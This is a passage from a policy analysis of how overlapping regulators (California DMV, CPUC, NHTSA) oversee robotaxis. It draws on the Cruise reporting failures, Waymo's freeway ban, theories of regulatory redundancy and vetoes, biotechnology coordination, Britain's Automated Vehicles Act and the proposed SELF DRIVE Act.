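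Each agency also tended to ask about its own part of the problem. The CPUC's analyst wanted to know whether the car had been carrying a passenger. The Cruise employee who called her did not mention the dragging. According to the declaration filed by the California Public Utilities Commission (2023), Cruise told her that the car had stopped immediately and contacted remote assistance, and did not offer her a recording. The employee remembered offering one, and internal messages from later that month support his account.

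The omissions in Cruise's written reports were worse, because a bad internet connection could not have caused them. NHTSA required a description of events before, during and after the crash, but Cruise left the dragging out of both the report it filed the next day and the ten-day update. A paralegal prepared both with little supervision. Cruise disclosed the dragging only in the 30-day report, after its owner, General Motors, intervened. It filed no narrative crash report with the DMV, because it read that requirement as covering only cars on a testing permit, and this car was in commercial service. Under that reading, a company had less to report to the DMV once it started charging passengers.

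Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not show an intention to mislead regulators. But the firm was working for Cruise and General Motors and interviewed no regulators. Stanford CIS (2024) also noted that the firm had not finished its document review and could not interview some employees. In November 2024, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that Cruise had accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Companies sometimes make such admissions to avoid a trial, but this one deserves more weight than a finding by the company's own lawyers.

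Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine under that agreement. NHTSA had already fined it $1.5 million over the incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report after last year's pedestrian crash* (2024). The CPUC's penalty was $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days Cruise withheld information (Carrier Management, 2024). These penalties totaled about $2.1 million, but losing the DMV permit hurt Cruise far more. It recalled the software in 950 vehicles but never regained permission to run without a human driver in California, and General Motors eventually closed the robotaxi service.

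### What the agencies still do not count

The California DMV has since closed the loophole for cars in commercial service. Under its *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), every permit holder must begin reporting a collision within five days. The reports follow NHTSA's format, and the DMV will keep requiring them even if NHTSA stops. Inside Global Tech notes that the rule overlaps with the federal duty. The overlap seems worth the small amount of extra work, but it alone would not have exposed Cruise, since the company could have sent the same incomplete account to both agencies.

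| Agency | Crashes | Miles |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Certain crashes across the country | None under its crash-reporting order |
| DMV | Crashes in California, under any permit | Monthly for test cars, quarterly for cars in deployment |
| CPUC | Has demanded details of particular crashes, including Cruise's | Quarterly data on passenger service |

It is now possible to calculate crashes per mile for California, but NHTSA's reports don't allow the same calculation for the whole country. Data on passenger trips alone would not be enough, because an empty robotaxi can still hit a cyclist. The Assembly's paper puts Waymo's driving in California at 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025, of which only 32.3 million were with passengers.

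The three agencies' routine reports also do not count near misses in commercial service. The DMV collects data on hard braking, which can be a sign of a near miss, but only from cars on a testing permit. The agencies' reports do not show how often a car needs advice from remote staff, either. A company could have an excellent crash record because its software drives well or because remote staff keep helping it, and a regulator would want to know which before letting the fleet grow.

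The DMV's reporting rule covers only some blocked streets. It requires a report when a car stops in a traffic lane and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it away, so a car that blocks a fire engine for ten minutes and then continues by itself doesn't count. Many of the 1,593 stops during the power cut may not count either, since Waymo's cars eventually finished their trips. Manufacturers of privately owned cars can also leave out the time and place of a breakdown, so if Tesla sells the Cybercab, a city may learn that some have blocked its streets without learning where.

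In 2024 the California Legislature passed *CA AB3061*, which would have required the DMV to consult the CPUC and the Highway Patrol on a single incident form and to publish the reports. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A single form would have made accounts easier to compare, but it would not have ensured that anyone compared them.

### Why regulators wait for one another

William Buzbee, a law professor, offers a general explanation for unused power in *Recognizing the Regulatory Commons* (2003). The name comes from the tragedy of the commons, in which herders ruin a shared pasture because each gains from adding another animal while all of them bear the damage. In Buzbee's version, regulators share an opportunity to deal with a problem, and they use it too little. The argument runs roughly as follows:

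1. A harm crosses the boundaries between regulators. Urban sprawl, one of Buzbee's main examples, depends on local zoning, state roads and federal spending.
2. Several regulators could act on part of the harm, but none has clear primary responsibility.
3. The first to act pays for the research, fights the lawsuits and angers the industry. Others share the benefits, and a partial solution may earn it little credit.
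4. A regulator that does nothing risks little, because the public can blame all the others as well.
5. Citizens don't know whom to ask for help, so none of the regulators comes under much pressure.

Every regulator may therefore hold back, even if all of them consider the harm serious. The argument depends heavily on the third and fourth premises. If acting first brings fame, or if voters reliably punish one particular agency for inaction, the incentive to wait largely disappears.

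Uber's tests in Arizona partly fit the theory. The state could regard the technology as NHTSA's responsibility, while NHTSA could regard test driving as the state's. California, by contrast, made its DMV responsible by statute in 2012, and the DMV had testing rules two years later. But Arizona also wanted the jobs and prestige that came with the cars. A state competing for an industry might leave it alone even if no other regulator existed, so the theory isn't needed to explain what Governor Ducey did.

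A more basic objection is that agencies often want more power. The economist William Niskanen argued in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) that officials try to enlarge their budgets. Such officials would see a problem that no agency has claimed as an opportunity. NHTSA is now planning tests of driving behaviour, and lawmakers in New Jersey want to specify a robotaxi's sensors, so they do not appear to be waiting for someone else to act. After the Cruise crash, the DMV, NHTSA, the CPUC and federal prosecutors all acted within about thirteen months.

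The political scientist James Q. Wilson gave a more careful account of agencies' ambitions in *Bureaucracy* (1989). He thought they valued autonomy and often avoided tasks that were difficult, controversial or likely to bring them into conflict with rivals. His account is consistent with both patterns. Punishing a company that has hidden a pedestrian's injuries is popular, and the evidence already exists. Reviewing dozens of test plans before anyone gets hurt is tedious, and people rarely notice when it prevents an injury. Buzbee's theory is therefore more convincing about prevention than about regulators' response to a notorious crash.

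The regulatory commons explanation is also hard to test. An agency may stay out because it lacks staff, because the industry lobbied it or because it thinks rules would be premature. Showing that a regulatory commons exists requires evidence that officials held back because they expected someone else to act or feared bearing the burden alone. The NTSB's findings on Herzberg's death don't establish that. CPUC staff left a problem to another regulator when they sent San Diego's trolley concerns to the DMV, but they were following the state's division of work, and nothing suggests they were trying to avoid the burden of acting first.

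## When several regulators cover the same risk

When several regulators cover the same risk, each may wait for the others to act, as Buzbee's theory predicts, but one may also catch a danger that another has missed. The political scientist Martin Landau defended overlap in his 1969 paper *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, though reformers who want tidier government tend to see it only as waste.

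### The case for spare parts

Landau began with an emergency landing he had been through as a passenger. The pilot told him afterwards that something had been wrong with the rudder, but he had made up for it with other features of the aircraft. Landau wrote that a commercial airliner is "a very redundant system", which is why it performs so reliably.

Many administrators had the opposite ideal, in which only one unit does each job. Every unit then has to work for the whole to work. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a blog post that quotes Landau at length, gives the example of a 100-step process in which each step goes right 99% of the time. The whole process goes right only about 37% of the time. Landau's alternative came from the mathematician John von Neumann, who had shown that a system with enough spares can be far more reliable than any of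 its parts. Each spare multiplies the chance of total failure by a fraction, so a few spares can make total failure much less likely.

Redundancy also helps an organisation notice its mistakes. *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (Acquisition Talk, 2021) quotes Landau's warning that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect error. An agency that reviews a product alone may never discover its mistake. If two agencies review the same product and disagree, at least one is wrong, and both have reason to review it again.

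### Three approvals or three checks?

Suppose a driverless car has a dangerous fault, and each of three agencies has a 20% chance of missing it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 20% × 20% × 20%, or 0.8%. Out of 1,000 such faults, a single agency would miss 200, and all three would miss eight.

That result depends heavily on the regulators being independent, which they often aren't, because they get their data from the same company. Suppose there is a 0.1 chance that the company's data omits the fault, so none of the three agencies can detect it, and that otherwise they do as well as before. The chance that the fault gets through is then 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.008), or about 0.107. After its crash, for example, Cruise left the dragging out of what it first told both NHTSA and the CPUC.

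Adding a fourth agency would reduce the figure only to 0.101, and no number of agencies could bring it below 0.1. Halving the chance that the data hides the fault would reduce it to 0.058. A government that can fund only one improvement should therefore probably choose an independent source of information over another reviewer.

Aircraft designers have also mistaken separate systems for independent ones. The DC-10 airliner had three hydraulic systems, each with its own pumps and fluid, and the industry considered it impossible to lose all three. In 1989, the tail engine of a DC-10 broke apart over Iowa, and the debris disabled all three systems. More than 100 people died in the crash landing.

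The benefit also disappears if the agencies look for different things. Suppose one agency checks the brakes, another the driving, and another the arrangements for passengers in trouble. Each fault then has only one reviewer, who misses it with probability 0.2. If a car has one fault of each kind, the chance that at least one gets through is nearly half.

| Arrangement | Chance that a given fault gets through |
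|---|---|
| One agency | 0.2 |
| Three agencies, independent, looking for the same fault | 0.008 |
| The same three, with a 0.1 chance that shared data hides the fault | 0.107 |
| Three agencies, each looking for a different fault | 0.2 |

Approval from several regulators therefore does not by itself mean that a risk has been checked several times. In *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, Blanken and Lepore make a similar distinction in military planning. They identify four kinds of structure that planners might call redundant, but label only one of them "true redundancy".

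Although California's robotaxis need two state permits and a federal certificate, only the DMV judges their driving. If the software cannot recognise a closed road, the DMV is the only agency likely to find out before passengers do.

This division may be reasonable, because a single agency responsible for brakes, driving and stranded passengers might do all three jobs badly. Specialists may well bring the miss rate for each fault below 0.2, but that improvement would come from their expertise, not from the number of agencies that sign the permit.

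### The cost of wrong refusals

Reviewers also make the opposite mistake and refuse safe systems. If a company needs approval from three agencies, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a safe system, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), or about 27%.

Governments can change this by changing how many approvals a company needs. With the same three agencies and independent mistakes, the results are:

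| Rule | Dangerous system gets through | Safe system refused |
|---|---|---|
| One agency decides | 20% | 10% |
| All three must approve | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| Two of the three must approve | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| Any one approval is enough | 48.8% | 0.1% |

Requiring two approvals out of three beats a single agency on both counts, and is the most attractive version of Landau's point. But the rule only makes sense when all three agencies judge the same thing. If one agency judges the brakes, another the driving, and the third the passenger safety plan, a car with bad brakes could be allowed on the road with two approvals.

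When each agency looks for a different fault, a government usually has to require approval from all of them. If three agencies each err independently with probability 0.1, the chance of a wrong refusal is still 27.1%, but only one agency checks for each fault. Dividing a review between specialists can therefore produce as many wrong refusals as having every agency check for the same faults, while giving much less protection.

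How much these refusals matter depends on how many applicants are dangerous. Suppose 100 companies apply and ten have dangerous systems. Moving from one agency to three independent ones that must all approve would stop about two additional dangerous systems, but would also refuse about 15 additional safe ones. That might be worthwhile if a dangerous system could kill hundreds of people, but might not be if it would mostly inconvenience other drivers. Refusals are also rarely final, since a company can usually fix its application and try again, so a safe system that is refused is often just delayed.

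*Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, by Xiong, Wang and colleagues, found that more bureaucratic redundancy went with higher compliance costs in partnerships between government and private contractors in China. Some of those costs may bring added protection, which a study of contractors' burdens would not measure.

### Too many vetoes

A stronger objection to multiple approvals comes from property theory. In 1998, drawing on Russia's move from socialism to a market economy, the law professor Michael Heller described the "tragedy of the anticommons", the reverse of the tragedy of the commons. When too many people can keep others out of a resource, hardly anyone uses it. Heller's best-known example was Moscow's shops, many of which stood empty while traders sold goods from kiosks on the pavement outside.

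In *Symmetric Tragedies* (2000), Buchanan and Yoon turned this into an economic model. They imagined a car park next to a village, with plenty of free parking a mile away. To use the car park, a driver needs a green permit from one seller and a red permit from another.

Suppose 120 drivers would use the car park if it were free, and each $1 added to the total price would deter ten of them. A single owner would earn the most by charging $6, which would attract 60 cars and bring in $360. Sixty is also the efficient number of cars in the model, because any more would cause too much congestion.

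Two independent sellers do worse. If the red permit costs R dollars and the green one G, the green seller earns 10G(12 − G − R), which is highest when G = (12 − R)/2. The red seller faces the same problem, so both end up charging $4. Each driver pays $8 for both permits, only 40 drivers park, and the sellers share $320. Both sellers would earn more if each charged $3, but each has a reason to raise the price because the other bears part of the loss when fewer drivers park.

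More sellers make this worse. With n sellers, the number of cars falls to 1/(n + 1) of the number that would park if parking were free, so with nine sellers only 12 cars would park. Buchanan and Yoon thought this helped explain how modern regulation wastes value.

The analogy has limits, though. The permit sellers keep the money, whereas the DMV doesn't profit by holding out for more. Parisi, Schulz and Klick apply the model to regulators in *Two Dimensions of Regulatory Competition*, and acknowledge that an agency may care about its mission instead of money. In that case, their formal result holds only if the agencies' missions conflict, although they think the intuition survives as long as the missions don't fully coincide. The DMV wants safe driving and the CPUC wants safe passengers, which are different aims but hardly conflicting ones.

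A regulator also has less freedom to refuse than an owner does. The seller of green permits can refuse anyone for any reason, but CPUC staff could not refuse Waymo's San Diego service just because the local transit agency objected.

The most important difference is that the model includes no harm to people outside the car park. In the model, an empty space is always a loss if there are too few cars. But refusing a robotaxi permit may be exactly what the public needs if the car is dangerous. The theory describes the losses from vetoes well but doesn't account for the harm they prevent.

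Buchanan and Yoon's argument applies better to cities than to state agencies. They open with Adam Smith's remark that the Danube was of little use to Bavaria, Austria and Hungary compared with how useful it would be if one of them owned its whole course. Twelve cities along a robotaxi route would be in a similar position if each had a veto. Even if each city had only a 5% chance of refusing, independently of the others, there would be a 46% chance that at least one refused. A city could also demand a payment or a special service for its residents, and it would bear little of the loss to passengers who were only passing through.

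Parisi and colleagues add that the opposite problem arises when approval from any one regulator is enough. In their invented example, a Ministry of Beards and Mustaches and a Bureau of Mustaches and Beards both license barbers. There will tend to be too few barbers if each needs both licences, and too many if either licence is enough, since a barber refused by one office can still get a licence from the other.

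### Agencies that rely on each other

The arithmetic so far assumes that an agency works just as hard whether or not others are doing the same job. Michael Ting's *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) drops that assumption. In his model, a political leader chooses how many agencies should handle a task, and the agencies choose their own policies or effort levels. Ting found that several agencies can do worse than one, because each may leave the work to the others.

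An example, which is not Ting's, shows how this could happen. Suppose a careful review misses a fault with probability 0.2 and a quick one with probability 0.6. A careful review adds three more points to an agency's burden in staff time than a quick one, and a fault that reaches the public adds ten points in blame and regret.

- An agency working alone will be careful. Care cuts its chance of missing the fault by 0.4, which saves it four points on average and costs three.
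- With three agencies, care by one of them only matters if the other two miss the fault. Even if both do quick reviews, this happens with probability 0.36, so being careful saves only about 1.4 points and still costs three.
- All three therefore do quick reviews, and together they miss the fault with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.216. The single careful agency missed it with probability 0.2.

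Unlike the regulators in Buzbee's commons, all three agencies have read and signed the application, so the system appears to outsiders to be working. A legal duty to approve or refuse does not solve this problem, because it cannot easily specify how carefully an official must consider the application.

The result in this example depends on the numbers, and it would reverse if careful reviews were cheap enough. The example also assumes that agencies fully share the blame. If the public always blamed the agency whose specialty was involved, that agency would have much more reason to be careful.

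Ting found that redundancy can help when agencies want something different from the leader who gives them the task, but that it helps less if even one agency shares roughly the leader's goals. A legislature that thinks its current agency is too friendly to an industry therefore has a better reason to add another than one that is happy with its agency. Ting also found that a second agency may be unnecessary if the leader can take the job away from the first.

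Evidence from real agencies gives some support to both sides. *Redundant Accountability* (2010) examined public bodies with more than one overseer and found that, despite the drawbacks, extra overseers could make unwanted behaviour more likely to be discovered. Those overseers were monitoring agencies rather than approving machines, so we can't infer from this finding how hard three safety regulators would work on the same car.

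### Overlap by design

Legislatures sometimes create overlap deliberately. In *Administrative Law Goes to Wall Street* (2014), Jacob Gersen argued that the shared powers in the Dodd-Frank Act, which reformed American financial regulation after the 2008 crisis, were mostly intentional.

Gersen gives two standard reasons for sharing power between agencies: expertise and competition. Even if the Securities and Exchange Commission knows the most about a financial product, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures and many other derivatives, may have useful knowledge to add. Competition helps because Congress cannot easily tell whether an agency has learned its subject. If two agencies share a subject, Congress can later give the whole job to the one that has learned it, which gives an agency that wants to keep its powers a reason to study.

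The argument from competition works only if the agencies want to keep the job and believe they might lose it. Gersen himself cites Wilson's observation that agencies often shun new responsibilities. Ting's result also suggests that competition might be unnecessary, because a credible threat to remove an agency's powers might be enough to motivate it even without a rival.

Gersen also cautions that sharing enforcement power may not increase enforcement. Under parts of Dodd-Frank, either of the two commissions may enforce the other's rules. This should increase enforcement because a company has to worry about both, but cases cost money, and each commission might prefer that the other bring them. He also warns that when Congress sees only the results and not each agency's effort, sharing a task can encourage both to neglect it.

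Some overlap is unplanned. Several congressional committees have power over energy, for example, and each can create a programme under an agency it oversees without anyone deciding that two programmes would be better than one. So when a legislature defends an existing overlap as a safeguard, it is worth asking whether the agencies have separate information and whether anyone planned for them to check each other.

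Shared power also doesn't guarantee complete coverage. Gersen treats sharing power and covering every risk as separate choices, so Congress can give two agencies the same power over one risk and give no agency power over a related one. Robotaxis in California are nearly such a case, since three agencies collect reports on them but none routinely counts near misses in commercial service.

### Waymo on the freeway

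Waymo's freeway driving in 2026 offers a real test, because federal and state regulators both had power over the same dangerous behaviour.

On 18 May, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on freeways. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reproduces a post in which one passenger wrote that his car "blasted through cones" and sped away from the police. Waymo paused its freeway service that month. It then recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles, according to KSTE's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026), and updated the software to improve how the cars recognise such zones and choose their routes. The cars began returning to freeways on 29 July, according to *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026).

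The fix lasted about fourteen weeks. The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates the construction-zone incident on Highway 101 to 5 November, six days before the DMV's freeway ban.

The order bars Waymo from testing or carrying passengers on California's freeways. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* reports that the order will stay in force until the company shows the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action. Waymo told Paoletto that it had paused freeway rides in its other markets to evaluate its performance, and that the Highway 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions.

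The episode is good evidence for having a second regulator with a different power. NHTSA has no finished standard for driving that it can use to test a repair after a recall. The software update may have made such incidents rarer, but it hadn't ended them. When the cars went wrong again, the DMV could first keep them off the freeways, without waiting for another recall, and then make Waymo prove that the next fix worked. Waymo could no longer decide for itself when the cars were ready in California.

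This case is much weaker evidence that two regulators will catch a danger before it reaches the road. In both May and November, the problem emerged when the cars drove into construction zones. Only the DMV had reviewed the driving in advance, so two independent reviewers never had the chance to examine the same fault.

The agencies may not have been fully independent afterwards either. A DMV spokesman told KQED that the new incidents followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions" taken after 18 May, but it is unclear from his statement who imposed the restrictions. If the DMV helped decide when Waymo could return in July, its November order partly corrected its own mistake. That would still be useful, but it would not be a case of one regulator correcting another's mistake.

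Nobody can know what would have happened with only one regulator. NHTSA might have pressed for another recall, and Waymo might have stopped on its own, as it did in May. The national pause also does not clearly prove that California's order protected passengers in Arizona. Potter notes that the pause came days after the order, but the incidents alone would have given Waymo a reason to check cars everywhere, because its cars all run much the same software.

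It is also too early to say whether the order restricted too much or too little. Construction workers have little protection from a car that ignores a closure, and a regulator shouldn't have to wait for one of them to die before acting. But a freeway ban sends some trips onto city streets, where there are more pedestrians and cyclists. To compare the risks, the DMV would need to know how often Waymo's cars enter closed zones per mile, how often human drivers do, and how many crashes the longer street routes cause. If the ban causes more injuries than it prevents, refusing to allow the cars on freeways will have been a mistake.

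*Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S.* (Anderson, 2026) reported on 20 November that Waymo had paused freeway driving across the country. Waymo cannot resume in California until it satisfies the DMV, but in Phoenix it can resume when it thinks its cars are ready, unless Arizona or NHTSA steps in.

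## Ways of joining divided authority

California's freeway ban on Waymo applies only in California, and no law requires Arizona's officials to study the evidence behind it. People use "joining up the system" to describe two different reforms. Congress could give NHTSA the whole job of overseeing driverless cars, or it could leave the states' powers alone and make the regulators share what they learn.

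### Three separate choices

Camacho and Glicksman (2013), in *Functional Government in 3-D*, divide the design of public authority into three questions:

- Is authority centralised or dispersed? Texas centralised it by barring cities from regulating driverless cars.
- Is it distinct or overlapping? California's DMV judges the driving and the CPUC judges the passenger service, so their authority is mostly distinct.
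- Do the regulators coordinate or act independently? After the Cruise crash, each agency dealt with the company separately.

A legislature can change one of these without changing the others. For example, California could order the DMV and the CPUC to exchange crash recordings and leave their powers as they are.

Reformers often centralise authority or remove overlap when the problem is poor coordination. *Differentiating Centralization and Coordination in National Intelligence after 9/11* (2019), a book chapter, examines what goes wrong when Congress confuses centralisation with coordination. Critics complained after the attacks that intelligence agencies had not shared what they knew, but creating a new office above them does not by itself make them share it. *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation* (2019), from the same book, deals with the confusion of overlap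 with poor coordination. If two agencies contradict each other, a legislature may take the subject away from one when it only needed to make them coordinate, and so lose the check that a second agency provides.

The answers can also differ by function. A government could collect crash reports in one national database and still let each state decide who may operate. Camacho and Glicksman conclude that the best arrangement depends on the context, so their scheme is more useful for diagnosing a problem than for choosing a remedy.

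### Tools for agencies that stay separate

Freeman and Rossi (2012) argue in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* that merging agencies will not solve the problems of shared authority. Such sharing is too common for mergers to eliminate. A review of their article on Jotwell, a legal scholarship site, counts fifteen federal agencies in food safety and twelve that deal with exports. A merger also creates new boundaries. An agency for driverless cars would have to divide responsibilities with the agencies for ordinary cars, taxis and roads. NHTSA and FMCSA are already in the same department, but their limits on exemptions still differ.

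Freeman and Rossi recommend tools for agencies that remain separate. Each has limits.

| Tool | What it can repair | What it cannot repair |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to consult | Ignorance, by bringing one agency's knowledge to another before a decision | Indifference, unless the law also requires an answer or consent |
| Agreement between agencies | Confusion about who leads and who tells whom | A serious conflict, because either side can usually leave |
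| Joint rule | Contradictory demands on the same company | Differences between the statutes behind the rule |
| Direction from the centre | Deadlock between agencies that answer to one president | Limits set by Congress, or disputes with the states |

Duties to consult vary in strength. At El Paso, the Pentagon had to coordinate with the FAA but did not need its approval. *NEPA, the ESA, and the Tradeoffs of Interagency Coordination* (Camacho and Glicksman, 2019) compares a weak and a strong version of the duty in environmental law. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, an agency planning a major project must obtain comments from agencies with relevant expertise but may then go ahead against their advice. Under the Endangered Species Act, it must consult the federal wildlife agencies and also ensure that the project is unlikely to jeopardise a protected species. The stronger duty is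 harder to ignore, but it gives the consulted agency something close to a veto, with the drawbacks of one.

Agreements between agencies are cheaper and quicker. Most interagency policymaking is voluntary, according to *When we walk in the White House, we’re joined at the hip*. The FAA and the Pentagon reached their laser agreement within two months of the El Paso closure. A standing promise to share crash recordings would have helped the DMV after the Cruise crash. Regulators can also meet regularly, as Britain's digital regulators do in a joint forum. But courts rarely enforce such agreements, and new leaders can drop them.

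NHTSA has also written rules jointly with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). A car's carbon dioxide emissions depend almost entirely on how much fuel it burns, so the EPA's emission limits and NHTSA's fuel economy standards constrain the same engine. In 2010 the two agencies issued matching standards for model years 2012 to 2016, so that a manufacturer could design one national fleet to satisfy both. The arrangement depended on both agencies being willing to take part. In 2021 the EPA revised its standards alone, and NHTSA followed with its own rule months later.

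A president can order executive agencies to cooperate, or hold back a rule until they agree. Such intervention can cause delay, as with the drone rule that has been under White House review since July, and can conflict with duties that Congress imposes. *Congress's Agency Coordination* (Shah, 2019) warns that coordination required by statute may blur accountability and weaken the president's control over agencies, though some legislators would consider weaker presidential control an advantage.

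None of these tools can create a power that no agency has. If no regulator has the authority to act when a general-purpose chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, an agreement among regulators will not supply it.

### Biotechnology since 1986

The United States has tried for decades to govern biotechnology almost entirely through existing agencies. In June 1986 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology. It was based on the judgments that existing statutes were mostly adequate and that regulators should look at what a product is and does, rather than whether it was made by genetic engineering.

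The Department of Agriculture therefore took engineered organisms that might harm plants, the EPA took pesticides and certain microbes, and the FDA took food and drugs. When several agencies had to review one product, the framework called for one of them, the lead agency, to run the review. Under a 1992 revision, agencies were to concentrate on products that pose unreasonable risks. A 2017 revision set out which office handles which kind of product and worked through hypothetical examples. Because the framework was White House policy, it could not change the statutes the agencies worked under.

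Oxitec, a British company, releases engineered male mosquitoes, which do not bite and carry a gene that kills their offspring before they mature. Repeated releases should shrink the population of *Aedes aegypti*, the species that spreads dengue. The mosquito control district in the Florida Keys wanted to try the engineered mosquitoes.

1. The FDA took the case. Its reasoning was that inserted DNA alters an animal's structure or function, which brings it under the law on animal drugs. In August 2016 the agency found that a trial would have no significant effect on the environment.
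2. Local voters had their say that November in a non-binding referendum. Monroe County as a whole approved, but residents of Key Haven, the proposed site, did not.
3. In October 2017 the FDA issued guidance that moved such mosquitoes to the EPA. If the maker intends them to reduce the number of mosquitoes, they are a pesticide. If it intends them to prevent disease, they remain a drug.
4. Oxitec applied to the EPA with a newer mosquito and received an experimental permit in spring 2020. Florida and the control district also approved, and releases began in 2021.

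Nearly five years passed between the FDA's finding and the first release. Oxitec caused some of the delay by changing the mosquito. But the choice of regulator also depended on a distinction between controlling mosquitoes and preventing disease, which means little in practice, since the district wanted fewer mosquitoes largely because they spread disease. Another Oxitec insect, a moth whose caterpillars eat cabbages, went to a third regulator, the Department of Agriculture, which permitted a field trial in New York in 2017.

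The move to the EPA was still sensible, because an agency that assesses pesticides knows more about releasing something outdoors to kill insects than one that assesses drugs for cattle. The framework's weakness was that nobody gave the EPA responsibility until a company had spent years with the other agency.

The FDA kept authority over most other engineered animals, though animal-drug law has remained an awkward fit for them. In 2015 it approved a fast-growing salmon, which it treated legally as an animal containing a new drug. A federal court upheld the FDA's authority over engineered animals in December 2019, but ruled in November 2020 that the agency had not properly assessed what would happen if the fish escaped and established themselves in the wild. Weeks later the Department of Agriculture proposed to take over regulation of most engineered livestock. The FDA's commissioner refused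 to sign the agreement, another health official signed it in his place, and the next administration did not complete the transfer. In April 2025 the FDA approved a pig that resists a serious respiratory disease, again under animal-drug law. The same month, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress had created, called for simpler routes to market and exemptions for familiar products.

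Engineered varieties now cover more than 90% of American maize and soybean land, while the FDA has approved only a few engineered animals for food. The framework does not explain the whole difference, because farmers wanted the crops and many shoppers disliked the idea of the animals. But officials had long experience with crops, and an engineered maize plant is still a crop. A fish regulated as a drug was much further from anything Congress had in mind when it wrote the statute, and coordination between agencies could not change the statute's wording.

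### Britain rewrites the roles

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives central government most of the powers over driverless cars that the United States divides between NHTSA and the states. The Act followed a joint review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission.

| Question | Who decides | Who is responsible afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Can the vehicle drive itself safely and legally? | The Secretary of State for Transport, who authorises it | A company known as the authorised self-driving entity, for how the vehicle drives |
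| Who oversees trips with nobody on board able to take over? | The Secretary of State, under a licensing scheme | A licensed operator, which may be the same company |
| May it carry paying passengers? | A national authority, by permit | The permit holder |
| What are the rules on a particular street? | Largely the local traffic authority | Whoever is responsible for the driving |

The Secretary of State must judge vehicles against published safety principles, which by law must aim for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. This process approves the driving itself in advance, and American federal law has no equivalent.

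The Act also sets out who is responsible for the driver's duties. While an authorised system is driving, a person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car behaves, though not for matters such as insurance. The authorised company faces fines, or the loss of its authorisation, if the car drives badly. It commits a crime if it gives the government false safety information or withholds information it must provide. A company in Cruise's position could therefore be held responsible for an incomplete form filed with one regulator.

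Local authorities keep more power than San Diego has. A robotaxi service that resembles a taxi or private hire service needs consent from the authority that licenses taxis in the area, which in London is Transport for London. That authority can therefore block the service, and might do so to protect the existing taxi trade. A service that crosses several licensing areas may need several consents. Councils also keep control of most speed limits and parking rules, but the Act provides for them to supply these in digital form, which should help companies follow rules that differ from street to street.

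The Act received royal assent in May 2024, but most of it is still a plan because its main parts depend on later regulations. In June 2025 the government said that small commercial pilots could begin in spring 2026 and that it would implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, passengers would ride in pilot vehicles before the authorisation system existed. The Act is good evidence that a legislature can assign every role in one statute, but it will take years of driving to find out whether the roles work.

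### The argument for federal preemption

Congress could shift authority to the federal government by overriding state rules. The leading bill is the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (Bill Sponsor, 2026), which Representative Latta introduced on 5 February. As introduced, it would require a manufacturer to develop a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its driving system poses no unreasonable risk. Once the manufacturer had one, no state or city could prohibit it, "in whole or in part", from selling the system or introducing it into interstate commerce.

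The argument for this has three premises:

1. Design can be separated from operation, so Washington can take the first and leave the second to the states.
2. One design standard is cheaper than fifty.
3. A federal standard will exist to replace the state rules.

If all three are true, preemption removes cost without removing protection.

**Design and operation.** According to Fischer (2026), in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*, the Department of Transportation's September strategy leaves the division between design and operation unchanged. But in the strategy, the department accepts that a traffic violation by a driverless car may also be evidence of a defect. The bill has a similar difficulty because it leaves traffic law to the states, yet its list of competencies for driving systems includes complying with state and local traffic law and responding to school buses.

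The division could still work if states wrote the traffic rules and NHTSA checked whether cars could follow them. It is harder to decide what a state may do when cars don't follow them. The bill preserves state power over traffic, congestion, registration, insurance and several other subjects, but does not mention permits for driverless operation. California could argue that its freeway ban restricts how Waymo uses its cars, not whether it may sell them. Waymo could answer that it doesn't sell cars and instead brings them into commerce by running a fleet. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* reads the clause broadly, as stopping states from restricting vehicles whose makers have a compliant safety case. On that reading, the bill threatens the power that California used against Waymo in November.

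**Differing state standards.** NHTSA warns of a "harmful patchwork" of state laws, according to AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA Introduces New Automated Vehicle Framework*. The worry is well founded for hardware. If New Jersey required extra sensors and another state required different ones, a manufacturer might need to build two cars or one needlessly expensive car. Permits like California's add paperwork and delay, but they don't require Waymo to build a different vehicle for each state. Its software would have to follow local traffic rules even under a single federal standard.

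States also try out ideas that the federal government can later copy. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) describes a bill that would require companies to answer a 24-hour emergency line within 30 seconds and let officials order cars away from an emergency. California already had both rules. A single national rule saves money if it is a good one, but a bad rule would then apply in every state.

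The third premise is the weakest, because NHTSA has not yet issued any standards for driving behaviour. The agency's head told Bloomberg, in an interview that Claims Journal republished, that it aims to finish the first ones before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. In September they had not reached even an advance notice, an early step that invites comment before the agency proposes a rule. NHTSA is also relying on a three-year partnership, announced in July 2026, with an arm of SAE, the engineering standards body. If the partnership runs its full three years, it will end some months after that target.

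The bill has its own timetable:

| Step | When |
|---|---|
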